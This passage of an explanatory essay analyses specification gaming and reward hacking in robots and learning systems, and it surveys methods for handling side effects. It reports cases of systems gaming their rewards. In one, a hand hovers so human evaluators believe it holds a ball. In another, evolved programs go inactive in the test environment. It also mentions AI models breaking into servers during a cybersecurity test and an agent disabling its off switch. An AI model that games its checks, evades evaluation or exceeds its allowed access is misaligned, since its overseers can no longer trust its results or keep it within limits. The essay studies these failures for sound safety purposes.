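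A hobbyist called Custard Smingleigh reported this result on Twitter. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the collection that Krakovna and colleagues drew on, quotes the post. Smingleigh had connected a neural network to a Roomba, with a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers on the back". The result is easy to believe, but the entry links to no video or measurements, so the only evidence is Smingleigh's own account.

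Raising the fine would not help. Let the fine be $F$ points. Careful driving scores more than fast forward driving if

$$20 - F > 40 - 4F, \quad \text{that is, if } F > 6\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The careful vacuum also has to score more than the zero points it would get for standing still, so $F$ must be below 20. A fine of 10 would therefore be sensible if the vacuum could only drive forwards. But reversing earns 40 points whatever the fine is, because a reversing vacuum is never fined.

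The hobbyist could fix this by adding a rear bumper, which would lower the score for reversing to −40. Another fix, which needs no new hardware, is to reward only forward speed, since the controller sets the direction of the wheels. Under that rule, reversing would score no points, and with a penalty of 10, careful driving would score highest of the three, with 10 points. By the two questions for sorting failures, the rules were at fault, although a gap in the sensing let the robot gain points from that fault.

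The second repair leaves another loophole because nothing in the reward concerns cleaning. A vacuum that drives forwards at full speed in a small circle on open floor hits nothing, earns 40 points and cleans one ring of carpet. Learning programs do find solutions like this. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it earned points for moving towards a target and lost none for moving away.

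*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes an earlier physical robot that learned to reverse for similar reasons. The robot was rewarded for staying on a marked path, and its three actions were forward, left and right. It could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating left and right turns, and it learned to go back along a straight stretch instead of following the path round a curve. Its sensors were too limited for a reward based on its position, so the remedy was an extra reward for moving forwards.

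A vacuum with hand-written rules also lacks a rear bumper, and it also reverses, though only briefly after each bump. Suppose it spends 5% of its time in reverse and, while reversing, hits something every ten seconds. In 40 seconds it has an average of 0.2 collisions that its bumper can't register. With the same bumper in the same room, the learning vacuum has four, or 20 times as many, because optimisation has led it to drive in the direction its bumper doesn't cover.

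### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state exactly when a proxy reward leaves room for specification gaming. They compare the true reward, which reflects what people want, with the proxy, which the machine receives. In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. Its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, and the true reward is the sum for the rooms cleaned.

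Let $J_1$ be the proxy's total for a set of rooms and $J_2$ the true total. The proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that the two scores rank in opposite ways:

$$J_1(S_1) > J_1(S_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(S_1) < J_2(S_2)$$

A proxy that gives one point for each room, regardless of the room's value to the owner, passes this test. It scores two rooms above one, which matches the owner's preference because even the two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together, while the most valuable room is worth 2. All three rooms are also worth more than any two. Ties in the proxy's scores, such as between the attic and the kitchen, don't contradict the owner's preferences.

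The same proxy would fail if the kitchen were worth 3 instead of 2. The owner would then prefer a clean kitchen (worth 3) to a clean attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together), but the proxy would give the kitchen one point and the other two rooms two points.

Narrow sensing can also make a proxy hackable. If the owner's values are the original ones but the sensor that awards the points doesn't work in the attic, the proxy values are 0 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. Cleaning the kitchen alone earns 2 points, and cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 1.5. A robot with time for only one of these two jobs would clean the kitchen, although the owner values the attic and bedroom more, at 2.5.

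Hardly any proxy is unhackable once the robot can mix its behaviours in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is available, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies the same way or when one of them is constant. For example, under the one-point-per-room proxy, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns 1 point, while one that always cleans the attic and, one time in ten, the bedroom as well earns an average of 1.1. But the first robot is worth 2 to the owner and the second only 1.15.

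The reversing vacuum's reward is hackable under this definition, because it ranks reversing above careful driving, while a count of real collisions ranks it below. A coverage score is hackable too. A run that covers the whole floor and smears a mess scores higher than one that skips the dirty patch, but the family would prefer the second run. The formal definition identifies where optimisation could do harm, but it doesn't settle which reading of specification gaming is right, because an objective is hackable whether or not anything is learning from it. A maker can ship a hackable objective for years and have trouble only when somebody starts optimising for a higher score.

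*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three kinds. A *misweighted* proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance. For instance, a reward for managing traffic may weight journey time too heavily relative to the hard acceleration that raises emissions. An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, and a *scope* misspecification measures the right quantity over only part of the domain. The reversing vacuum's reward has a scope misspecification, since it counts collisions only at the front. Changing the fine changes only the weights, so no choice of fine could repair the reward.

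Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments, trained agents on the proxies and evaluated them by the true reward. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the behaviour shifted sharply once the model reached a certain size, so a company that had tested a small model would have had little warning. The problem persists in far more capable systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently in search of information that would help them pass.

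### A flipped block and a hidden ball

Two 2017 experiments with robot arms show what a learning process can do with an incomplete rule and with an incomplete view. In the first, Popov and colleagues wanted an arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. This is hard to learn from a single reward at the end, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks anything. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping.

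One of these steps was lifting the red block. The arm received a reward when the block's bottom face was higher than three centimetres, which usually means the arm is holding the block in the air. But the arm learned to turn the block over where it lay, so that its bottom face was on top. It didn't then place the upturned block on the blue one, presumably because the reward was fixed and didn't increase with height above the threshold.

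Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The rule omitted these conditions even though checking them would have needed no better sensors, since the reward already used the block's position.

Christiano and colleagues tried to train a simulated hand to grasp a ball. They had people watch clips of the hand and judge which were better, rather than writing a formula for a good grasp. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these judgements, and the hand learned from the reward model. This approach makes sense when people can recognise a grasp more easily than they can define one. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball.

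Here the narrow sensing was the evaluators'. They saw a flat picture from one side, in which a hand around the ball and a hand in front of the ball looked much the same. Let $v(w)$ be what an evaluator sees when the world is in state $w$, and let $R$ be the reward that follows from it. If the ball is in the hand in $w_1$ and behind the hand in $w_2$, then

$$v(w_1) = v(w_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad R(v(w_1)) = R(v(w_2))$$

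Hovering and grasping earned the same reward, and hovering was easier, so the robot learned to hover. The robot's sensors may have provided all the information it needed to grasp the ball, and better ones would have made no difference. A second camera for the evaluators, at right angles to the first, would have shown the gap between the hand and the ball.

Hovering got good marks, so the learning process reinforced it. This could happen without the controller containing anything about evaluators or cameras, although people often describe it as the robot tricking its evaluators.

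A third case from *Specification Gaming Examples* lies between these two. A robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker, and an image classifier trained on pictures of success and failure supplied the reward. The arm learned a peculiar movement to which the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The training pictures included no failures of that kind. The camera may well have captured the difference between this movement and a real success. If so, more training pictures could have fixed the classifier without a new camera.

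In the proof about indistinguishable situations, a robot's controller gets the same input in two situations that need different actions. It does the wrong thing in one of them, and chance decides how often that one comes up. In these experiments, the reward is the same in both situations, so the learning process can steer the robot into the wrong one every time. A 5% gap in a camera's field of view might therefore cause a failure in 5% of cases or in nearly all of them, depending on whether a learning process is optimising a reward that relies on that camera.

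### Comparing the cases

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a robot is gaming its specification. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) illustrates this with a teaching exercise in which a simulated agent should avoid pits and students change the reward for falling into a pit. If that reward is above about 7.8, falling into a pit is the best policy. At 20, an exact calculation shows that the best policy is to fall into the nearest pit, and the agent learned this policy in all ten training runs.

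At 5, the agent would still have earned more by avoiding the pits, but it headed for one because it hadn't learned enough to find the better policy. The exercise's designers at first took this for reward hacking too. More training would correct this behaviour, whereas it would reinforce the behaviour in the first case. So it is worth asking whether stronger optimisation would make a robot's behaviour worse, as well as whether the robot met its specification and whether optimisation found the behaviour.

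The table applies these questions to the robots discussed so far, along with the reversing vacuum and the two arms.

| Case | Did it satisfy the design specification? | Did optimisation find the behaviour? | Would stronger optimisation make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum that turns back at dark stripes | Yes | No | No |
| Vacuum and the sleeper's hair, Changwon | Probably | Apparently not | Unclear |
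| Vacuum that spread pet waste, Arkansas | Yes | Apparently not | Yes, if it improved coverage |
| Security robot and the emergency button, Huntington Park | Apparently | Apparently not | No |
| Hospital robot on the oncology ward | Yes | No | No |
| Delivery robot cutting across a scooter, West Hollywood | No, it should have given way | Unknown | Unknown |
| The same robot's full stop | Yes, by Serve's account | Apparently not | Unlikely |
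| Cruise car pulling over | Apparently, given its readings and map | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Car that soaks pedestrians to save time (example) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversing vacuum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm that flips the block | Yes, for the lifting reward | Yes | Depends on the rest of the reward |
| Hand that hides the ball | Yes, as the evaluators saw it | Yes | Probably |

None of the documented failures in products has a "yes" in the middle column, so none is a known case of specification gaming on the narrow reading, although several qualify on the broad one. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies publish little about how they develop their controllers, and some of these robots surely contain parts that learned from data. Serve's system for predicting what pedestrians will do is a likely candidate. But such a system would normally learn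 to predict accurately, and cutting across a mobility scooter doesn't make a prediction more accurate, so the system could have contributed to that failure without gaming its specification.

The flipped block is hard to classify without knowing how much the arm could earn by stacking. If a finished stack earned much more than a lifted block, flipping was a poor policy even under the reward as written, and a better learner would have gone on to stack. The arm would then resemble the agent that headed for a pit worth only 5 points. If the arm could get no more from stacking than from flipping, better learning wouldn't have fixed the problem.

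The answers in the last two columns differ for the vacuum in Arkansas. Better coverage would have spread the mess further, but smearing does not itself increase coverage, so selecting for coverage would not select for smearing. Nobody has suggested that the robot learned to spread the mess. The reversing vacuum, by contrast, gets its high score by colliding in ways that its reward does not register.

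### Side effects and misgeneralised goals

The car that soaks pedestrians has a "yes" in every column, yet its harm is a negative side effect rather than specification gaming. The distinction depends on how much the intended outcome includes. The car succeeds if the outcome is "the passenger arrives", but if it is "the passenger arrives and nobody gets drenched", the car fails and the soaking counts as specification gaming on the broad reading. On that reading, any side effect becomes specification gaming if the description of the intended outcome is detailed enough.

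Asking what the machine gained is a better way to distinguish side effects from specification gaming. A car that doesn't slow down for a puddle saves a few seconds, but soaking people doesn't make it appear to have completed the trip. The robot hand in front of the ball only appeared to have done its task. When a vacuum sucks up an earring, the loss is a side effect, because the floor really is clean. Smearing pet waste is more than a side effect, because it leaves the floor dirtier than before.

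Leaving something out of a reward can cause both these failures and specification gaming. In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses different kinds of terrain. None of the places she considers contains lava, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary value. If the robot meets lava, it may drive across it. *Inverse Reward Design* classes this as a negative side effect of a misspecified reward. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour everywhere Alice had considered, so no test in those places could have revealed the difference.

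*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training and departs from it elsewhere. Suppose a vacuum earns one point per gram of dirt it picks up, and this is exactly what its makers want. In all the training rooms, the dirt lies along the skirting boards, so the vacuum could score equally well by learning to seek out dirt or to follow walls. If it learns to follow walls, then in a home with crumbs under a table in the middle of the room, it will circle the walls competently and leave the crumbs.

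One can distinguish the two failures by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original reward. The reversing vacuum still scores 40, so its reward is wrong. The wall-following vacuum picks up almost nothing in the new room and scores close to zero, so its reward was right but it learned the wrong behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, count the training environment as part of the specification. By that definition, the unrepresentative training rooms were a specification error too, but the two failures still score differently and need different repairs. The wall-following vacuum needs more varied training rooms, while the reversing vacuum would keep reversing however many rooms it trained in.

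Goal misgeneralisation doesn't clearly fit any of the robots in the reports. The Roomba j7+ may be the closest, because its camera software learned partly from Play-Doh models of waste. If it drove through a wet patch that looked nothing like those models, the most natural explanation would be that it failed to recognise the patch, while its instruction to avoid waste remained intact. The cause would be harder to determine for a robot trained end to end, from camera image to wheel command, because nothing in its program would separate recognising waste from the goal of avoiding it.

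### Engineers as the optimiser

A good objection to drawing the line at learning is that engineers also select behaviour by its score. Companies write a version of a vacuum's rules, test it, keep the changes that improve the result and test again. If the score leaves something out, this search may produce a robot that exploits the omission, even though every rule is hand-written. The student who copies homework is already an example of a human gaming a specification.

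The objection is right in principle, and the relaxed avoidance thresholds that Dunkley described to CNET are a plausible example. If a company judges its team by how much sand the robot removes from a test carpet, the team will tend to build robots that keep going when they detect a possible obstacle. The managers have written a poor specification and the team has optimised for it. If the managers wanted a robot that was safe to leave alone in a house, the result would count as specification gaming on the narrow reading.

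Selection can also mislead people who have no wish to cut corners. Suppose every version of a robot has an even chance of avoiding each of six obstacles in a test, independently. The chance that a given version avoids at least five is 7 in 64, or about 11%. If the engineers try 20 such versions and keep the best, the chance that at least one avoids five or more is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{57}{64}\right)^{20} \approx 0.90$$

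In this example, the engineers will probably ship a robot that avoided five out of six obstacles in the laboratory but avoids half of those in people's homes. They chose a version that scored well by luck, and testing it again would reveal this. A robot that scored well because of a gap in the test, such as the absence of wet waste, would score well every time the test was repeated.

But the objection doesn't make every failure of a hand-written rule a case of gaming. The gap in the score must have favoured the behaviour over an alternative the designers would otherwise have chosen. In the invented example of the patch by the back door, engineers who had fully counted the mess in the score would still have told a robot without a camera to drive on, so the accident doesn't show that they were tuning to a bad score. If messes in a home were common enough to make skipping the patch the better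 rule, and the company kept the robot driving on because it scored only coverage, the failure could be attributed to the gap in the score.

The objection is weak for the Huntington Park robot. There is no sign that anybody tuned its response to the emergency button against a test, and a test in which somebody pressed the button and waited for the police would have revealed the problem. Cruise's collision software probably went through many rounds of testing, but its failure would count as gaming only if those tests had rewarded pulling over without covering cases where a person was under the car. The published investigation doesn't establish that.

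Unlike a learning program, engineers also know what the product is for. If they saw a prototype vacuum crossing the room backwards and knocking over vases, they would reject it whatever its score, while a program that runs thousands of trials overnight has only the score. Their judgement offers less protection when the fault is hard to see, and even less when a company has software propose and test new versions.

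Changing a test between rounds makes it harder to tune a product to the test, but may not prevent it. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an experiment in which a researcher tried to stop mutations from making self-copying computer programs reproduce faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Programs evolved that detected the test environment and stayed inactive there. When he randomised the test's inputs, other programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. Some of these passed the test by chance and copied themselves faster afterwards.

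## Planning methods for robots with incomplete instructions

Randomising a test makes it harder to exploit, but doesn't supply what the score left out. Some researchers instead try to make robots behave well despite incomplete instructions. One group of methods infers the missing wishes from the conditions in which designers tested the instructions. Other methods penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, have it ask people for feedback, or have people rearrange the room. Each depends on a person or machine detecting the hazard, or at least detecting something unfamiliar.

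### The stated reward as evidence

Alice's robot may drive across lava because she never considered lava when she wrote its reward. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes that the robot should treat her reward as evidence about what she wanted, and should take into account where she tested it. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

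$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r^*(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, M) \,\big]\Big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ is the reward Alice wrote, and $M$ is the training environment. $\xi$ is a route the robot might take in $M$ when it optimises $\tilde r$, so the expectation measures how good those routes are under $r^*$. $\beta$ reflects Alice's competence. At zero she might have written any reward, and at a high value she almost certainly wrote one of the best available. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine this likelihood with its prior beliefs and get a probability for each candidate true reward.

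Suppose the true reward for a route is a sum over its squares, with one weight for each kind of terrain. No route on Alice's training map crosses lava, so the lava weight never enters the sum. The formula therefore gives the same likelihood whether lava is worth −100, 0 or 100. The robot learns from training that dirt is better than grass, but its beliefs about lava do not change.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot off the lava. In an invented example, a shortcut has four squares, two of them unfamiliar, and a detour has eight familiar ones. The robot loses one point for each square it crosses, and an unfamiliar square is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10 to its score.

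| Route | If unfamiliar squares add −10 | If they add 0 | If they add 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average score takes the shortcut across the unfamiliar squares. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore has the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour around them. The paper acknowledges that the robot would also make the detour if those squares held a pot of gold.

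The experiments simulated a robot on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test map. In the easier versions, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, Alice had forgotten that lava might exist and had built no indicator for it, but the robot received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. When Alice's reward used these numbers directly, the robot still avoided the lava, whose readings followed a different pattern from those in training.

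Results were worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. It had no category for lava, so it put every lava square into one of those three and was fairly likely to label at least one a target. The raw readings contained evidence that the lava squares were unfamiliar, but that evidence was lost when the classifier reduced them to labels.

A second sensor can preserve such evidence. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but on the new terrain one reported grass and the other a target. A robot that took its reward literally might go to those squares. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as a target.

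The method can work without a lava detector, as long as the robot's sensor readings near lava differ from those in training. A bump-and-turn vacuum gets no unfamiliar reading from an earring, so the method won't stop it from picking the earring up.

The true reward also has to be among the candidates the robot considers, or at least close to one of them. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that represents terrain only by its colour values and scores it with a weighted sum of those values. Probably no choice of weights would express what Alice wants.

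*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) objects that the method assumes the reward was correct in the training environment. This is a serious problem for the vacuum that learned to reverse. Its reward already led to reversing in the room where the hobbyist trained it, so the formula would count reversing as evidence of what the hobbyist wanted.

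### Penalising changes to the surroundings

Krakovna and colleagues propose a method that doesn't involve guessing what the designer wanted. The robot loses points whenever it makes some states of its world unreachable. For each action, it receives

$$r - \lambda\, d(s; s'), \qquad d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

The task reward is $r$, the state after the action is $s$, and the baseline $s'$ is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. In the simplest version, $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the robot can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. The penalty $d$, called *relative reachability*, is the share of all states $S$ that the action has put out of reach. The designer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

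In a simple example, a robot moves on a floor with two rows of three squares. It starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, and a vase stands in the square between them. Driving straight through takes two steps and breaks the vase, while going round by the bottom row takes four. The robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is intact and any of six once it is broken, so there are 11 states. All of them are reachable at the start, but after the vase breaks, the robot can no longer reach the five states in which it is intact.

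The penalty is therefore $5\lambda/11$, or about $0.45\lambda$. If the robot loses one point per step, it loses two extra points on the detour. It takes the detour when $\lambda$ is above 4.4, without needing to be told that vases are valuable.

However, the vase must be part of the robot's model. Suppose the robot's state records only its own position. The model then has six states instead of 11, and the robot can reach all six whether or not it has broken the vase. So $d$ is zero, and the robot drives straight through the vase however large $\lambda$ is.

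The robot's behaviour also depends on the choice of baseline. In one of the simulated tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot takes the sushi off the belt, because that state can't be reached again once the customer has eaten it. Another test rewards the robot for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, it includes a broken vase, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

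Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by predicting the delayed effects of each choice. With this baseline, relative reachability led to nearly optimal behaviour in both worlds and in a third, where the robot could push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces reachable states with goals. Its method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the robot a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves the vase. The designers don't need to know which goals matter, because randomly generated ones work. The default was thirty goals, but five were enough.

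The method penalises gains as well as losses in the robot's ability to pursue goals. A robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. In five small simulated worlds, the full method gave the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learning program did so in only two.

Using inaction as the baseline can leave harm unpenalised, as Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the car does nothing, it crashes, and judged against that outcome, spilling coffee inside it incurs no penalty. A delivery robot that stops on a kerb ramp and leaves a wheelchair user in the road also incurs no penalty, because stopping matches the baseline.

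All of these results come from grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing. They say the exact version of their measure isn't practical in anything more complex, partly because it compares every pair of states. A room with 1,000 possible robot positions and ten breakable objects has about a million states (1,000 × 2¹⁰), and so about a trillion pairs.

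Robot vacuums pose a further difficulty because cleaning is itself irreversible. Once the robot has picked up a crumb or an earring, it can't put either back. Even if it could tell the two apart, a penalty on lost states would be the same for both unless someone had weighted the states differently. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from people.

### Feedback after release

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties: how severe they are, whether anyone can reverse them, whether the robot can avoid them, how often they occur, whether they always follow from the action, whether the robot can observe them, and whether they prevent it from finishing its task. Five of the ten methods they compare work only for side effects the robot can observe.

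Human feedback can reduce the sensing and general knowledge a robot needs. To identify harm by itself, a robot must observe the harm and have enough general knowledge to recognise it. If a person supplies the judgement, the robot may only need to observe the conditions that lead to the harm. For example, a vacuum that cannot detect scratches could still learn to keep away from the piano if it can track its position in the room and the owner objects whenever it goes there.

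*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes how a robot can gather such judgements without overburdening its owner. The robot groups similar situations and asks most of its questions about the groups where earlier answers most corrected its predictions. It chooses the form of each question based on how much that form has taught it, how much effort it requires and how likely it is to get a reply. It then trains a classifier on the answers to predict side effects in situations nobody has judged, turns the predictions into penalties and replans its route.

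Human feedback can range from approving a single action to demonstrating a safe one, and the robot can also use the direction of a person's gaze. In one example, breaking a vase on carpet is mild and breaking it on a hard floor is severe. If people only approve or disapprove, the robot treats both as severe, because disapproval alone doesn't indicate how bad the outcome is. More detailed feedback lets it assign a penalty of 5 to the mild case and 10 to the severe one.

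Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings. They assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. The family in Arkansas could not have given immediate feedback, because they were asleep when their Roomba reached the puppy's mess.

Feedback also can't replace a missing sensor. In the invented example of the patch by the back door, a vacuum that can't detect the mess would get 998 approvals and two complaints in 1,000 runs, all for what it registers as the same situation. Saisubramanian and colleagues raise this problem of conflicting feedback for robots that can't fully observe their surroundings. If the vacuum averages the penalties, driving through still scores better than skipping the patch, so it continues to drive through even though the owner has taught it how bad the mess is.

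Once a robot has learned a penalty for a side effect, it must decide how much task performance to give up to avoid that side effect. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, give the task fixed priority over side effects but allow the robot some *slack*, a limited loss of task performance. If the quickest cleaning run takes 20 minutes and the slack is 10%, the robot may take up to two extra minutes to avoid side effects. If avoiding one would add three minutes, the robot causes it, however large the penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the approach is unsuitable where side effects are critical to safety.

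Two papers report tests of ranked objectives on physical robots. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes a test in a real household, where a robot had to monitor something, avoid a region and reach a goal. With no slack, the robot put monitoring first and incurred the penalty for the region, but with some slack it took a path away from the region and still headed for the goal.

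In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) studied robots whose side effects arise from their combined actions, such as several warehouse robots blocking a corridor with large shelves. A central program works out how much each robot contributes to a side effect and gives it a share of the penalty. In the physical test, two small wheeled TurtleBots made deliveries indoors, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable.

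| Method | Share of side-effect states encountered |
|---|---|
| Each robot plans only for its task | 40.33% |
| An earlier way of dividing the penalty | 38.86% |
| A reward that combines each robot's own task with consideration for others | 46.83% |
| Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method | 10.33% |

The new method cut encounters by about three quarters, while one of the alternatives increased them. But the central program already had a model of the side effects and their penalties. The test therefore gives good evidence that the robots could plan around known side effects, but little evidence about whether they could discover new ones.

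### Changing the room instead of the robot

The owner of a robot can often see a problem that the robot can't represent. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, make use of this by having a person modify the surroundings. The robot plans for its task and shows the person some sample routes. The person estimates the side effects and chooses the change with the highest value of

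$$U = \text{reduction in side-effect penalty} - \text{cost of the change}$$

The robot then plans again. If it can no longer finish its task within the allowed slack, or the side effects don't decrease, the person undoes the change and tries another.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid. Pushing the box over a rug or knocking over a vase incurs a penalty of 5. The robot's state consists of its position and whether it is pushing the box, so nothing in its program represents the rug. The person can choose from 24 changes, including covering the rug with a protective sheet, removing it, and moving the vase to a corner.

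Suppose the planner deducts 0.4 points for each square of rug it removes and 0.2 for each square it covers with a sheet. The rug covers 12 squares, and the robot would cross three of them, for a total penalty of 15 points. Either action avoids that penalty. The deduction is 2.4 points for the sheet and 4.8 for removal, leaving net values of 12.6 and 10.2, so the sheet is the better choice. The sheet also protects the rug whatever route the robot takes later, whereas moving the rug out of the robot's way helps only while the route stays the same.

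Saisubramanian and Zilberstein averaged their results over 100 trials. The simulated person needed at most five sample routes to choose a change that avoided the side effects without altering the robot's plan. Evaluating only three varied changes worked about as well as considering all of them. Plain feedback with a budget of 500 was no better than doing nothing, because when the person disapproved of an action, the robot often replaced it with one just as bad. Feedback worked better when the robot generalised from it to new situations.

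In a second simulation, between 10 and 300 cars drove over potholes. Filling a pothole carried a penalty of 2 points, as did driving fast through a shallow one. A shallow pothole that only one car would hit is therefore not worth filling, but if two cars would hit it, the repair saves 2 points overall. The repair also protects cars that had no part in the decision, whereas feedback has to reach each car separately.

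The method only works if owners are willing to rearrange things, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also ran surveys, with 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. About 74% of the household robot respondents were willing to put up a protective sheet to stop a cleaning robot from wetting the wall, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. Among the self-driving car respondents, 92.5% were willing to install a pothole sensor that limits the car's speed, and 62% of those would pay $50. The purchases were hypothetical, and people may be less willing if they have to replace the sheet every month.

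Some companies have already changed buildings for their robots. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare, which presumably helped the robots' sensors tell some situations apart.

In terms of the satisfaction argument, environment shaping makes an assumption about the world true instead of removing the robot's dependence on it. For example, an owner who picks up small objects before each run of a robot vacuum makes true the assumption that the floor is clear. The robot needs no new sensor, but somebody has to know about the hazard in time. The family in Arkansas could have prevented the smearing by shutting the puppy out of the room, but nobody could have cleaned up a mess that appeared after the family had gone to bed.

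### Robots directed by vision-language models

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. A robot's makers can give such a model the camera image and the owner's instruction and have it choose the next step. The model could supply much of what the designers never wrote down, because ordinary writing contains plenty of evidence that people value earrings and don't want dog mess on the rug.

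This knowledge concerns which actions are acceptable in a given situation and adds no information to the image. If two situations produce the same picture, instruction and history, the proof about indistinguishable situations applies to the model just as it does to a bumper switch. For example, a metal pan that has just come off the hob can look exactly like a cold one.

Broad knowledge can still help when the camera doesn't show a hazard, because the camera may show something associated with it. For the vacuum that can't detect the mess by the back door, driving on is the better rule only while messes are rare. Its camera might show a puppy's training pad. If the mess is there in 2% of runs in homes with such pads, driving on has an average penalty of 6 per run in those homes, compared with 0.98 for skipping the patch. A robot that skips the patch in these homes and cleans it in others does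 better than one that follows the same rule everywhere, although it still can't tell a clean patch from a dirty one.

Knowledge can also help a robot decide what to measure. A model could infer from a picture of a hob that the pan may be hot, and have the robot check it with an infrared thermometer. If the robot has no thermometer, it can treat every pan on a hob as hot, which hardly interferes with the task as long as it can use the handle. The same policy would interfere much more with tasks involving objects that are nearly always harmless and have no handle.

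A safety test for such robots should therefore separate knowledge from perception. If the question states that the pan is hot, a correct answer shows that the model can choose the right action for a hot pan, but not that a robot would notice one. A photograph of the pan tests both, but only if it contains some sign of the heat. If it doesn't, the best response is to check the temperature or act cautiously, and scoring only the final choice as right or wrong would partly measure luck.

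The scoring also has to include harmless scenes, because a score that counted only avoided dangers would give the top rank to a model that refuses every task. Suppose a test has 100 household scenes, ten of them dangerous, and the danger is visible in six of those ten. A model that recognises every visible danger but misses the others avoids six dangers. A model that refuses every task avoids all ten but does none of the 90 harmless jobs.

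### Too little caution and too much

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* notes that an inaccurate model may fail to predict a plan's side effects. A plan can therefore still cause side effects when the robot has calculated that it won't. The table applies each method to two problems for a robot vacuum: the earring on the carpet, and a wet patch that the robot detects as unlike anything in its training but has no category for.

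| Method | Earring with the same signal as a crumb | Wet patch that looks unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Picks it up | Goes round it |
| Penalty on changes | Picks it up | Goes round it only if its model predicts the smear |
| Feedback | Can't learn to spare earrings and still pick up crumbs | Can learn to avoid similar patches |
| Environment shaping | Safe if the owner removes the earring first | Safe if the owner closes off the area in time |

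No penalty weight changes the first three answers in the earring column, because the robot has nothing to attach the penalty to.

Caution is more justified for the wet patch, but a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar may often fail to complete its task. Suppose a vacuum has to cross 20 patches of floor in a narrow hallway to reach the kitchen, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking unfamiliar, perhaps because of a shadow or a new mat. The chance that all 20 look familiar is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If the robot refuses to cross any unfamiliar patch, it will fail to reach the kitchen on about 64% of its attempts.

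This limit was sharp in simulations by Turner and colleagues. Reaching the goal earned the robot 1 point and ended the run, after which it could achieve none of its extra goals. Their method scales the penalty for losing all of them to equal the weight $\lambda$, so finishing the task gave a net score of $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the robot never finished by reaching the goal. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the robot does useful work, which reduces the risk of releasing a robot that isn't cautious enough.

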